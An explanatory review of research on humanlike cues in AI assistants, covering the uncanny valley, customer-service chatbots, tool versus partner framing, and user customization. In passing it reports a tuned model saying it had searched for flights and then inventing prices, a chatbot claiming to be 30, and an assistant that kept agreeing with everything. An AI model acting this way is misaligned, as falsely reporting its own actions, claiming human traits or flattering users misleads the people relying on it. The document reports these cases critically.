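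Voices may not follow Mori's curve. Diel and colleagues found that distorting natural voices made them more uncanny. But *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes 2020 research by Kühne and colleagues in which the most humanlike speech did not consistently seem eerie or reduce trust. Synthetic speech has improved a great deal since then. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan and colleagues, 2025) found that copies of particular people's voices could sound as real as human recordings, and that listeners rated some AI voices as more trustworthy than human ones.

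A voice that passes for human has crossed what Mori called the uncanny valley. Listeners may still feel uneasy when they learn it is artificial, just as people are shocked to discover that a lifelike hand is prosthetic. Identifying the assistant as artificial at the start should reduce that unease, but Lavan and colleagues did not test this, because they asked about isolated recordings rather than assistants that people knew to be artificial.

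A realistic voice can also behave oddly. People liked Cheng and colleagues' voice agent less when it sounded busy with something else. That is more a problem of manners than eeriness, and researchers could not tell the two apart from a simple rating of how much people like a voice.

There is little sign that text-only language models produce a general uncanny valley effect. In a study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, humanlike cues put off some people in Japan but not participants overall. Writers in a study by Yin and colleagues complained mostly about what the assistant did, not how human its sentences sounded.

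### When cues promise too much

Humanlike cues can also raise expectations that a chatbot doesn't meet. A name and a conversational manner may lead a customer to expect it to understand an unusual problem and act on it, as a good employee would. If it offers a link to the help page instead, the customer compares it with that employee rather than with a search box. Psychologists call this mismatch expectation violation.

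*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) examined humanlike chatbots in customer service, using a large set of real conversations from an international telecommunications company and four experiments. When customers were already angry, a more humanlike chatbot left them less satisfied, lowered their opinion of the company and made them less inclined to buy from it again. Customers who were not angry did not react this way.

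The researchers traced the effect to customers' prior expectations. Customers expected a humanlike chatbot to be more effective, so its shortcomings disappointed them more. Anger probably matters because an angry customer wants an obstacle removed and is quick to blame whoever fails to remove it. Someone only asking about opening hours has less at stake and is less likely to discover the chatbot's limits.

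Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that humanlike cues did not make their chatbot seem more competent. This seems to conflict with Crolic and colleagues' work, but that work concerned what people expect beforehand, whereas Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants rated the chatbot after talking to it, when they could judge its ability for themselves. A name could raise expectations at the start of a conversation without affecting later competence ratings.

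Companies often put their most humanlike chatbots in customer service, where many people arrive with a complaint. The same design could work well for someone choosing a phone but badly for someone disputing a phone bill, and a company that tests its chatbot only on calm volunteers would not discover this.

### Whether better models remove the problem

When a chatbot solves the user's problem, there is no failure to disappoint them. Language models can handle many requests that the scripted chatbots of a few years ago could not, so this drawback of humanlike design should now be smaller for routine requests. In Araujo's experiment, where the chatbots usually completed the request, the humanlike one did not reduce satisfaction.

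But disappointment depends on the gap between what people expect and what they get, and better models raise expectations too. A user who has watched Maya make sense of a difficult contract may stop checking whether it has copied a date correctly. When it gets the date wrong, the mistake is more likely to go unnoticed, and more surprising if the user does find it.

Chatbots can also fail for lack of authority, however intelligent they are. A chatbot may correctly identify why a customer deserves a refund but be unable to issue one. Making it more fluent and sympathetic could make this worse, because the customer feels understood and then gets nothing. A plain form that rejects the claim doesn't first give the customer the impression that it is on their side.

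Names and avatars may also matter less than they did. When chatbots were clumsy, a human name was one of the few signs that a chatbot might be capable. A current model shows its ability in its first reply, so people's expectations may now come mostly from its fluent text. Researchers could test this by giving people the same model with or without humanlike cues, asking what they expect it to manage, and then making it fail in the same way for everyone. If the cues no longer changed expectations or disappointment, Crolic and colleagues' finding would apply mainly to earlier chatbots.

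### Effects on trust and use

The evidence is mixed on whether people have less trust in something that makes them uneasy. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that measured both unease and trust, or something close to trust. Many found that unease reduced trust, while others found no significant effect. Most of the studies used still images or imagined situations, and most relied on questionnaires. Several didn't produce any unease, so they can't show how it affects trust.

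Eeriness has changed people's opinions of characters more than their behavior toward them. In the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, a character's eeriness had no significant effect on how much money people entrusted to it in investment games or on how often people cut an encounter short. When people gave reasons for stopping, boredom had a larger effect than feeling unnerved.

Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp that may help explain the gap. People reported more trust in an adviser that looked more human, but whether they followed its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. If the same holds for unease, users may tolerate a slightly creepy assistant that does its job well. They would have less reason to tolerate one they use for company, since they want to feel comfortable with it.

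Unease may be most harmful at the start, when people know little else about the assistant. Someone who closes Maya after the remark about not sleeping won't find out how well it edits. Experiments that pay people to finish a task can't show how many would leave early, because participants have a reason to stay that ordinary users lack.

### Whether unease fades

At least some unease seems to wear off. In *Persistence of the Uncanny Valley*, Złotowski and colleagues (2015) had people interact repeatedly with robots that differed in how humanlike they looked. This made the robots seem less eerie, whatever their appearance. Most studies of the uncanny valley show each image for a few seconds, so they probably overstate how uneasy a regular user would feel.

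How much familiarity reduces unease about an assistant depends on the cause of the unease. People can get used to an odd voice, as they do to an unfamiliar accent. They can also learn what an assistant is bad at and stop expecting it, although they may have to relearn this if an update changes its abilities. But a writer who objects to Maya reading their drafts has the same reason to object after a month, and may object more after learning how much it has read. Familiarity could also make people more uneasy about what makes humans distinct, if each new model does something else that they thought only humans could do.

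### Testing whether halfway is worst

Designers sometimes take the uncanny valley to mean that an assistant should be either fully humanlike or fully machinelike, because anything in between will be worse than either. Yin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the U-shaped scores in their writing study.

To test this, researchers need more than two versions of an assistant. Alipour and colleagues cite two sets of minimum standards, one from Kätsyri and colleagues that calls for at least three levels of human likeness and one from Lay and colleagues that calls for at least five. Participants, not the researchers, should judge how humanlike each version is. The study should also measure eeriness directly, since people can dislike an assistant for many other reasons.

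Assistants are harder than faces to rank by how human they seem. Pictures of faces can run smoothly from robot to human, but nobody can say whether giving an assistant only a name makes it seem more human than giving it only a voice. Two assistants could both be "halfway" human and share no humanlike features. A fair test would therefore need several different partly humanlike assistants, all equally accurate and equally likely to interrupt.

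The claim would be wrong if people found the partly humanlike versions no eerier than the plain one, or if eeriness rose steadily with every added cue. It would also be in doubt if only one of the partial designs did badly, because the fault would then lie in that combination of cues. If the partial designs no longer did badly once the assistants stopped interrupting, that would point to bad timing. The claim would be best supported if several partial designs still did badly after the first few sessions and people stopped using them as a result.

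## Why users often prefer a tool

When Yin and colleagues asked writers whether an AI editor should be humanlike, the writers generally said they wanted a tool. That could mean three things. They may regard the AI editor as a tool, like a spelling checker. They may want it to behave like one, making edits without small talk. Or treating it as a tool may serve them better, for instance because they check its work more carefully.

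Whether people see an assistant as a tool, whether they prefer a plain one, and whether tool framing improves their work are separate questions. A writer may know that Maya is a tool and still enjoy the small talk, or prefer a plain assistant and write no better with it. There is fairly good evidence that people see assistants as tools while they are working, and some evidence that they choose plainer answers, though the plainer answer was often also the more useful one. There is little evidence on whether tool framing (presenting or understanding an assistant as an instrument the user operates) leads to better work.

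### How people classify an assistant

People often classify a thing by what they use it for. A car's navigation system may have a warm, natural voice, but most drivers still think of it as a tool because they turned it on to find an address. Similarly, a writer opens a text editor to finish a report. The editing assistant's name, Maya, and its greeting change how it presents an edit, but the writer still wants a finished report. If another program shortened paragraphs better, the writer would probably switch without feeling disloyal.

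Someone who opens the same assistant to talk about a lonely evening is partly looking for company. This may be why participants in Yin and colleagues' study had more mixed views about humanlike AI outside the writing task.

A review by Blut and colleagues, which Borges and Gill cite, also suggests that usefulness matters most. It pooled 108 samples with 11,053 people and found that seeing a robot or agent as humanlike moderately increased people's intention to use it. The increase came more from finding it intelligent, useful and easy to use than from feeling rapport with it.

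Most people do not think language models have much of an inner life. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 American adults without specialist knowledge rated how fully language models possess 40 mental capacities. On a seven-point scale, the average was 4.60 for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, and 1.75 for a group the researchers called emotional, which included having intentions and being self-aware. Participants in the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave higher ratings for consciousness, but they had just been chatting with a chatbot and most lived outside the United States.

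Views may also be changing. Slides from a Stanford lecture list people's completions of the sentence "AI is like...", including "a tool", "a search engine", "an assistant" and "a friend". Between 2023 and 2024, people came to see AI as 34% more humanlike and 41% warmer.

An agent's purpose does not always decide whether people see it as just a tool. Borges built an agent called Liv to run errands, and it once booked a restaurant table by phone. Yet he took off his gloves on a freezing chairlift to argue with Liv about a calendar conflict, and a friend in one of his group chats was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. Both reactions support Borges and Gill's view that placing an agent among a user's contacts and friends can make it seem like more than a tool. The friend's reaction still partly fits the idea that purpose matters, because she may have seen Liv mainly as another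 member of the group.

### How people treat artificial partners

If people see an assistant as a tool, we would expect them to work with it as readily as with a person but feel they owe it less. Zhou and colleagues' review found roughly this pattern when it compared artificial and human partners who performed equally well. The table adds to the results given earlier and shows differences in standard deviations, where a negative number means a lower score with the artificial partner.

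| Response | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as acting intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Holding the partner responsible for results | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Rating the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Behaving morally towards the partner, or feeling guilty | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Saying they trust the partner | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
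| Feeling in control themselves | 0.01 | −0.14 to 0.16 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value artificial partners about as much as human ones for their usefulness, but less in their own right. This is close to what people mean when they call something a tool.

Some of these gaps depend on how the partners looked and whether the interaction was real. People rated artificial partners as less competent than human ones when the two looked different (−0.61), but the gap was smaller and not significant when they looked the same (−0.17). Two partners can look the same without the agent looking human, for example when both communicate only by text. People also held artificial partners less responsible than human ones when they imagined an interaction, but the difference was not significant in the three studies where they had a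 real one.

The review also can't show what people want. Someone may feel little guilt towards a chatbot and still wish it were friendlier.

### Humanlike tone in the answers people choose

*HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) studied what people want using existing collections of paired answers to the same request, where someone had marked which answer was better. It compared the pairs with a new measure called HumT, short for humanlike tone, which estimates whether a text sounds more like something a particular person said or like something from an impersonal source, such as a manual.

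The measure relies on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to estimate how probable a string of words is. For a text *s*, the score is:

HumT(*s*) = ln [ ( P("He said *s*") + P("She said *s*") ) ÷ P("It said *s*") ]

P is the probability GPT-2 assigns to the whole phrase, and ln is the natural logarithm. The researchers used only the first 300 characters of each text and averaged 100 calculations.

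In an example with invented figures, GPT-2 gives "He said Hello!" and "She said Hello!" a probability of three in a million each, and "It said Hello!" two in a million. The ratio is (3 + 3) ÷ 2 = 3, and the score is the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, so the greeting has a humanlike tone. For a line of computer code, the figures might be one, one and four in a million, which gives a ratio of 0.5 and a score of about −0.7. A score of zero means that "it said" is as probable as "he said" and "she said" combined.

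To check the measure, four students judged whether samples of text seemed to come from a humanlike source. They largely agreed, and the texts they called humanlike had higher scores. The students knew about the project, so this is a weaker test than one with outsiders.

Preferred answers had a less humanlike tone on average in all five collections, which together supplied more than 400,000 examples. The difference was about 4% in PRISM, a collection of choices by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and 1% or 2% in the other four. In PRISM, preferred answers were 3% to 5% less humanlike on topics such as religion, elections and careers. The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

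The exception was greetings, where the preferred answers were 3% more humanlike, though Cheng and colleagues report that this difference was not significant.

The paper's explanation of the PRISM figure appears to swap two scores. It gives the average score as 0.08 for preferred answers and 0.04 for rejected ones, which would make the preferred answers more humanlike. But the same passage describes them as 4% less humanlike, and the published chart also shows them lower. With the scores switched, the ratio is about 1.04 for preferred answers (e to the power of 0.04) and 1.08 for rejected ones (e to the power of 0.08), a difference of about 4%.

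### Better answers or plainer ones

Three of the five collections are better evidence about users because they record people choosing between answers from AI models. In UltraFeedback, an AI model chose the better answers. Stanford Human Preferences consists of human-written Reddit comments ranked by readers' votes.

Even in those three, people may have preferred the chosen answers because they were more useful, not because they sounded less humanlike. One user asked how to make a piece of code asynchronous, so that it could run without holding up the rest of the program. The rejected answer began "No problem, I can help you with that!" while the preferred one began listing ways to do it. Another user asked a chatbot's age, and the preferred answer explained that it was an AI, while in the rejected one the chatbot claimed to be 30 years old.

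Cheng and colleagues argue that low information content is hard to separate from humanlike language, because casual phrases and filler take up space. Their argument applies less when a greeting replaces an answer than when it precedes one. Because HumT covers only the first 300 characters, an answer that opens with a pleasantry gets a high score no matter how good the rest is.

The average differences are also small. With so many examples, a difference of 1% can be statistically significant without mattering much to someone reading a single answer.

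### A model trained to sound less human

A better test is to change a model's tone and ask people which version they prefer. Cheng and colleagues did this with a version of Meta's Llama 3. They trained it on 500 pairs of answers, using direct preference optimization to make answers with the less humanlike tone more likely and the others less likely. They called the resulting model DumT.

DumT's answers sounded less human than the original model's. DumT also scored higher, 0.70 compared with 0.65, on RewardBench, a set of tests that check whether a model favors the better of two answers. The higher score may partly reflect style, because in one of the mathematics tests 94% of the wrong answers contained the word "I" and almost none of the right ones did. A model that avoids "I" has an advantage there without being better at mathematics.

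The researchers then showed people both answers to 500 requests where DumT sounded clearly less human than the original. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. DumT won 40% of the comparisons and the original won 36%, with no clear winner in the rest. The difference, about 200 requests to 180, was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. DumT did best on requests from PRISM, where it won 44% to 35%.

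People who preferred DumT's answers did so mainly because they found them "less wordy" and "more to the point", and because they disliked an AI expressing feelings it could not have. One user request was for advice on telling a five-year-old about a death in the family. The original model began by saying it was sorry, while DumT went straight to the advice. One person chose DumT because they disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry". Another complained that the original model's explanation of why the sky is blue had "bestie vibes".

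Others chose the original because it was "more human and friendly" or felt less robotic. People also disliked the answers when the researchers told a model to sound less human, often finding them mechanical and awkward, so someone who wants a tool may not want stilted prose.

Even this test changed more than tone. When a user called abortion murder and asked for the model's thoughts, the original model responded with a disclaimer that it was not a medical professional and a question about what the user thought. DumT's response set out the main views. People could have preferred that response regardless of its tone. The researchers also trained a control model on 500 preferred answers chosen without regard to tone, but they did not have people compare it with DumT. Some of DumT's appeal may therefore have come from training on better answers.

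The experiment gives reasonable evidence that designers can remove many pleasantries without making answers less popular overall, but it does not show that most people prefer answers without them.

### Why people ask for something more humanlike

These choices seem to conflict with the survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, mostly because the studies measured different things. In that survey, 76.2% of people wanted a more humanlike system than the one they had just used.

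HumT measures tone, so it detects "Happy to help!" but not whether an assistant remembers that the user is vegetarian. Many people in the survey seem to have wanted a chatbot that followed the conversation better, and they could still choose an answer without pleasantries.

The survey also recorded what people said they wanted, whereas the collections recorded which answers they chose. A person choosing between two real answers can see how much longer the extra friendliness makes an answer, but that choice doesn't show what they would enjoy over a month of conversations.

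Answer quality may also explain part of the conflict, since some of the preferred answers may have sounded less human only because they went straight to the task.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people four versions of one assistant. Two would keep track of the conversation well and two badly, and one of each pair would add pleasantries. If people described the versions that kept track well as more humanlike, and chose them with or without the pleasantries, the survey results and the choices would be consistent.

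### Changing only the description

A company can present the same assistant as a tool or a companion without changing what it does. Experiments that vary only the description prevent differences in answer quality from affecting the results.

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 140 people planned a trip from Montreal with what they thought was an AI travel assistant. Customer service workers secretly wrote the replies, without knowing how the researchers had described the assistant to each participant. Two groups read that it was modeled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", and two other groups read that it was modeled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager". A fifth group read no such description.

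An assistant impressed people more when it exceeded low expectations than when it fell short of high ones. People expected assistants described as a professional or an executive to be more usable than those described as a toddler or a teenager. After the conversation, however, they rated the toddler and the teenager as more usable (4.02 against 3.58 out of 5) and were more willing to keep using them (4.25 against 3.42).

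Two further experiments showed the drawback of describing an assistant modestly. In one, people who had used the "toddler" were more willing to continue with it than people who had used the "trained professional" (4.42 against 3.35). In the other, 80 people only read a description, and their interest in trying the assistant averaged 1.63 for the toddler and 3.35 for the professional. With so little interest in trying the toddler, most people outside an experiment would never have discovered how good it was.

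These experiments show that a description can change people's opinions of identical service. They don't show that tool framing works better than partner framing, because none of the descriptions presented the assistant as a tool. The size of the effect probably depended on having capable humans operate the assistant, since a weak assistant described as a toddler would have surprised people less.

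Chen and colleagues tested tool framing directly by showing most of their 470 participants a video under five minutes long before asking them to rate language models. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and explained which tasks suit them, and a third presented them as possible companions. A fourth group watched no video.

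The companion video led people to credit language models with more cognitive and emotional capacities, including ones the video had not mentioned. It also made the models seem more humanlike, though their average rating was only 2.62 out of 7, compared with 2.15 in the other groups.

People who saw the tool video trusted language models' output more than those who saw the companion video (4.77 against 4.31 out of 7). They also felt more confident about getting a model to do what they wanted than those who saw no video (5.39 against 4.70). The video's advice about suitable tasks, rather than the word "tool", may have caused these differences.

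More trust is useful only if people trust the right answers. Nine months later, the researchers asked 604 new participants to answer eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one answer said that people could scuba dive at a sunken city, then said that diving there was completely banned.

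The videos did not significantly change how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was 74% of the time after the tool video, 75% after the machine video, 77% after the companion video and 76% with no video. So the companion video changed what people believed about language models without making them rely on Theta more.

The machine video, which explained how language models work, made people warier of contradictions. They agreed with Theta's contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all participants. The video that called language models tools did not have this benefit, so knowing how an assistant can fail may protect users more than knowing that it is a tool. But half of the contradictory answers reached the right conclusion, so rejecting more of them would not by itself make people more accurate.

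### Users' sense of control

Another argument for tools is that people feel in control of them. Someone who drags a slider to brighten a picture knows they caused the change, but if they ask an assistant to improve the picture, they may feel that the result is partly the assistant's.

Psychologists distinguish the immediate feeling of having caused something from a judgment made afterwards. They can estimate the feeling without asking about it, because people who deliberately cause an event tend to perceive the gap between their action and its result as shorter than it was. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) used this method in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* to study what happens when a computer carries out an instruction.

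In the main experiment, participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost-shaped character moved that way, winning or losing points. In some rounds, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In others, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

The 47 people in the analysis underestimated the gap between their keypress and the voice by about 42 milliseconds, a sign that they felt they had caused the computer to speak. They did not underestimate the gap between the voice and the character's movement, even when they had chosen the direction. An earlier experiment with 35 people also found no sign that they felt they had caused the final movement. But when asked directly, people said they had mostly caused the movement when they chose the direction, and mostly had not when they pressed the space bar.

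Those judgments were accurate, since people who pressed the space bar could not choose the direction. The result suggests that giving a specific instruction helps people see an outcome as their own. A writer who tells Maya to cut a paragraph to three sentences will probably feel more responsible for the result than one who asks Maya to "make this better".

That difference has little to do with whether Maya seems human. The synthetic voice was the same throughout, and Didion and colleagues did not compare a humanlike computer with a plain one. In Zhou and colleagues' review, people felt about equally in control with artificial and human partners. A plain assistant that rewrites a document unasked could leave a writer feeling less in control than a chatty one that waits for precise instructions.

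Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a small amount of computer assistance preserved people's sense of control, but a large amount reduced it even when it helped them reach their goal. Some users might accept feeling less in control in exchange for better results on a tedious job, but not on a personal essay.

### The case for a partner

Presenting an assistant as a partner can encourage people to explore what it can do. In an experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, participants who read a warmer description of the assistant, for instance as a toddler or a trained professional, wrote more to it (101 words on average, compared with 82). They also tended to ask more questions, such as about luggage and hotel facilities, and were more willing to cooperate with the assistant afterwards. Asking more questions may get users a better result, although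 the experiment did not measure the quality of the travel plans.

The idea of a tool also fits some jobs poorly. A person operates a hammer moment by moment, but may leave an AI agent to work alone for an hour. They need to explain their aims, answer its questions and review its decisions, much as they would with a colleague. Thinking of the agent as a partner might remind them to provide the background a colleague would need, though nobody has shown that it does so better than a form with a field for background.

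For some purposes, users want an assistant to be social. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people favored more empathetic language when they wanted emotional support. Xiao and colleagues argue that designers should judge humanlike cues by the function they serve. By that standard, an expression of sympathy could be worth keeping in a conversation about grief but not in an answer about code.

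Calling an agent a tool can also hide its social effects. Not everyone in Borges and Gill's group chats had chosen to use Liv, and Liv could store what they posted in a memory that belonged to Borges alone. The friend with the baby photo had accepted Liv's presence but had not been told how it handled her messages. Calling Liv only a tool would not have made her feel less ignored, and it could have made the question of consent easier to overlook.

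These points support having an assistant work as a partner more than they support giving it a human name or feigned feelings. An assistant can use a plain voice to ask about the user's aims, admit uncertainty and point out a mistake.

### Shneiderman's case for tools

Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, has been the best-known critic of humanlike interfaces for more than thirty years. In a 1993 style guide, he called the habit of describing technology in human terms "Humpty Dumpty syndrome." According to Cheng and colleagues, he objected that such language can mislead users, confuse them and undermine their sense of humanity. They give the example of a computerized quiz, which could open with the humanlike "Hi! I am going to ask you some questions" or the plain "This is a multiple choice exercise."

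Chen and colleagues' companion video led viewers to credit language models with abilities not mentioned in it, which gives some support to the worry about misleading people. But it did not make them rely on Theta more, so a false belief about what an assistant is may not lead to a bad decision. The worry about humanity is harder to test. Cheng and colleagues found that humanlike answers from language models also tended to sound warmer, more feminine and lower in status, and they warn that this could reinforce stereotypes about women. They used GPT-2 to measure these qualities too, by comparing phrases such as "she said" and "he said", so the links may partly reflect that model's own associations.

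Shneiderman also argued that people should be able to predict what software will do, control it directly and take responsibility for the result. In public debates in 1997, Pattie Maes of MIT replied that people had too much information and too many tasks to manage by hand, so they would need to delegate some work to software agents. Maes added that an agent did not have to look or act like a person.

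Maes's case for delegation is stronger now that many people hand whole tasks to AI assistants. It is still unsettled whether these assistants should seem human, but Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less on that question than the debate suggests. People who delegate a task still need to know what the software did and be able to undo it.

Another reply is that most users aren't fooled. People can thank an assistant or enjoy its jokes while knowing that it is software. The objection then applies mainly to statements that a user might reasonably believe. "Happy to help!" probably misleads few people, but a chatbot that claims to be 30 years old could mislead users.

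A plain tone doesn't guarantee honesty. When someone asked Cheng and colleagues' models for the cheapest flight from Rome to Vienna, the original model began "I'd be happy to help". The plainer version, DumT, began "I've searched for the cheapest flights", then listed dates and prices. Neither model was connected to a flight search, so DumT had not searched and the prices were made up. The person who compared the two answers preferred DumT's because it was less wordy.

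## Choosing which humanlike cues to use

Designers can add or remove most of an assistant's humanlike cues separately, so they can ask what each cue does for the user and whether a plainer feature would do the same job. For instance, an assistant like Maya doesn't need a cursor to show a writer where the next edit will appear.

Developers often lump humanlike cues together. In focus groups that Díaz, Shelby and colleagues ran with 30 American tech workers in late 2023, participants used "humanlike" to describe fluent grammar, jokes, apologies and even a car that drives itself. One engineer doubted that anyone could write guidelines for a humanlike AI, asking, "how can you even define what it is to be human?" The researchers want companies to be more specific about which humanlike qualities they are aiming for.

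Published research gives designers limited help in choosing humanlike cues. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies of the ethics of humanlike chatbots and found little work that turned evidence about users into concrete design advice.

### What each cue does for the user

The alternatives in this table are suggestions, and most still need testing against the cues they would replace.

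| Cue | What it can do for the user | A plainer way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and face | Show which agent wrote or changed something | A role label and a color |
| First-person emotion | Acknowledge how the user feels | A remark about the user's situation |
| Small talk | Put a newcomer at ease | Sample requests in the empty text box |
| Voice | Leave the eyes and hands free | A neutral voice |
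| Deliberate delay | Very little | An immediate answer, or a progress message if the work takes time |
| Visible activity | Show where the assistant is working | A shaded paragraph or progress marker |
| Acting unasked | Catch problems the user has missed | A list of suggestions that waits in the margin |

A name is useful when several agents work in one document, because people need to know which agent changed a sentence. "Proofreader" identifies an agent as well as "Maya" does, and it also describes the agent's job. A face is harder to justify in a work tool. Names and photos have done little to make people want to use chatbots, and they made one chatbot less appealing to shoppers buying something embarrassing.

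Whether an assistant should express emotion is a question of honesty as well as taste. If a writer describes an awful week, Maya can reply "That sounds exhausting" without claiming to feel anything, while "I'm heartbroken for you" claims an emotion. The first reply may comfort people slightly less, and a developer could test this by comparing the two.

Ferrario and colleagues suggest that humanlike chatbots could help people who find formal interfaces intimidating. Small talk might help these people, but so might a few sample requests, which regular users can easily skip.

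Voice is the hardest humanlike cue to replace, because someone who is driving can't read a reply and some blind users prefer speech. Designers can still choose how expressive the voice is. In Fang, Liu and colleagues' trial, people spent more time each day with an engaging voice than with text, but the longer use didn't show that they were better off.

A deliberate delay has the weakest case. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, it only made the same model's answers seem more thoughtful.

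An assistant can be useful at work by showing that it is active and by offering help unasked, and it can do both without imitating a person. A small label in the margin, such as "3 suggestions", would let a writer finish the sentence before looking. Interrupting makes more sense when waiting would cause harm, for example when the writer is about to send a contract to the wrong client.

### One style for everyone

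The simplest strategy is to give an assistant one plain style and keep it. People learn what to expect, and testers have only one version to check. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky's plainer model, DumT, was also about as popular as the friendlier original.

A plain style fails when someone wants comfort or company. A person who writes that their mother has died may not want only a numbered list of funeral tasks.

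There is better evidence that a humanlike style improves how people feel in the short term. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein in which humanlike cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on responses such as attitudes, rapport and trust. The effect varied with the type of cue, the task and how structured the conversation was. But a chatty style can make things worse with an angry customer, and Ferrario and colleagues note that humanlike cues can also frustrate experienced users.

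Yin, Chiang and colleagues advise making an assistant either fully humanlike or fully machinelike, which would mean choosing one style or switching between them. Either style is awkward for a general-purpose assistant, because the same person may ask it to fix a spreadsheet and, an hour later, to help with a letter of condolence.

### A style for each task

An assistant could instead change its manner to suit the task. *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) asked 327 office workers at a large technology company what they would want. Each worker tried a GPT-4o chatbot for seven uses, including coding, scheduling and workplace wellbeing, and used sliders to set five of its traits from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The chatbot changed its replies to match.

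One of the traits was personification. At the lowest setting, the chatbot gave bare information and rarely used "I". At the highest, it told stories as if from its own life.

| Trait | Average setting | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 2.58 | Customer service, 2.89 | Gaming, 2.10 |
| Personification | 2.68 | Story writing, 3.08 | Coding, 2.14 |
| Empathy | 2.70 | Wellbeing, 3.41 | Coding, 2.14 |
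| Sociability | 2.53 | Story writing, 2.92 | Coding, about 2.0 |
| Humor | 2.14 | Story writing, 2.67 | Customer service, 1.77 |

Workers' preferences for the traits did not rise and fall together. For customer service, they wanted more formality than for any other use, above-average empathy (2.96) and very little humor. A single setting that ranges from "machinelike" to "humanlike" could not produce that combination.

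Workers also disagreed with each other. Judging from the published standard errors, their personification settings for any one use had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points, more than the 0.94-point gap between the averages for coding and story writing. Setting personification by task alone will therefore often give workers more or less of it than they want. Workers in technical jobs chose less personification than those in business jobs (2.44 against 2.83), while age and gender made no significant difference. Twelve people objected to a chatbot displaying empathy in any of the seven uses.

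The chatbot could not carry out the tasks, so these settings show what people imagined they would want. Someone trying to fix a bug before a deadline might want even less chat than the participants chose with the sliders. All the participants worked for one company in the United States, and spent only about four minutes on each use.

A model may not follow a setting even when the setting is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when a user expressed sadness, GPT-4o tended to show moderate or high empathy even with the empathy slider at its lowest. They then instructed the model to check each reply against the settings and revise it, and workers rated the match between settings and replies at 3.75 out of 5. Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but an assistant that adapts by itself must also work out what the task is. For example, a programmer might ask for help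 with a bug and mention that they could lose their job over it.

### Letting users choose

If people want different things, the obvious answer is to let them choose. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had made lasting customizations to an AI, such as by using ChatGPT's custom instructions or creating a Gem, a custom version of Gemini.

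Of 1,071 people in the United States and Britain who had experience with AI assistants, 858 had not customized one in a lasting way or weren't sure whether they had. At most 20% had done so, and some of those had misunderstood the question. People who had only picked a different voice from a menu may not have counted that as customizing, so more may have changed simple settings. Still, most users will probably get the company's default settings.

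The final sample of 169 people often had several reasons for customizing. The researchers offer these shares as a rough guide:

| Reason for customizing | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| More useful practical help | 83% |
| Emotional support or companionship | 40% |
| More trustworthy or reliable answers | 24% |
| More pushback and honest criticism | 19% |
| A different degree of human likeness | 14% |
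| More creativity or playfulness | 14% |
| An extension of their own thinking | 10% |

Some people who adjusted how human the AI seemed wanted it to sound less robotic, while a few wanted it to seem more like a tool. One explained, "I'd rather it be colder, so I feel a bit more in control."

These are good reasons to give people separate controls. A person might want an AI that is friendly and also tells them when their argument is weak, but with a menu of one "friendly" and one "blunt" personality, they would have to choose. Timing and visible activity need their own switches too, since a writer may like Maya's tone and hate the cursor. Each switch would be easiest to find beside the thing it controls. For example, a writer could click on the cursor to hide it.

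About 70% of participants revised their first attempt. One participant could not get the AI to stop agreeing with everything, however they worded the instructions. A setting that doesn't work may be worse than no setting, because the user believes they have dealt with the problem.

Customizing an assistant can also change how people feel about it. Some of Skjuve and colleagues' participants felt closer to an AI they had customized, and some used it more. The researchers warn of "pseudo-autonomy", where people feel in control of a system whose limits the company sets. They also describe an experiment by Song and colleagues in which people who had customized an AI were more forgiving of its mistakes. Forgiving a clumsy phrase is harmless, but people might also become less careful about checking the AI's facts.

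### Whose manners the assistant copies

Humanlike design usually resembles some people more than others. Rizvi and colleagues interviewed 16 people in the United States who research, design or build humanlike AI. One wanted a system to be "cute, perky, and friendly". Another thought communicating only by text was "overly robotic".

These choices can work badly for some neurodivergent users, a group that includes autistic people and people with ADHD. Rizvi and colleagues cite research in which autistic people preferred text because it was clearer and put them under less social pressure. Twelve of the 16 developers had not considered what neurodivergent users might need.

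Other participants guessed what neurodivergent users needed. One left out humor because these users might misread it, and another assumed they would need a robot to motivate them. Making jokes optional would have been better than removing them for everybody, and asking neurodivergent people to test the system would have been better still. One developer who had designed for neurodivergent users said they greatly appreciated it. Six participants blamed their organizations' priorities for the lack of attention to accessibility.

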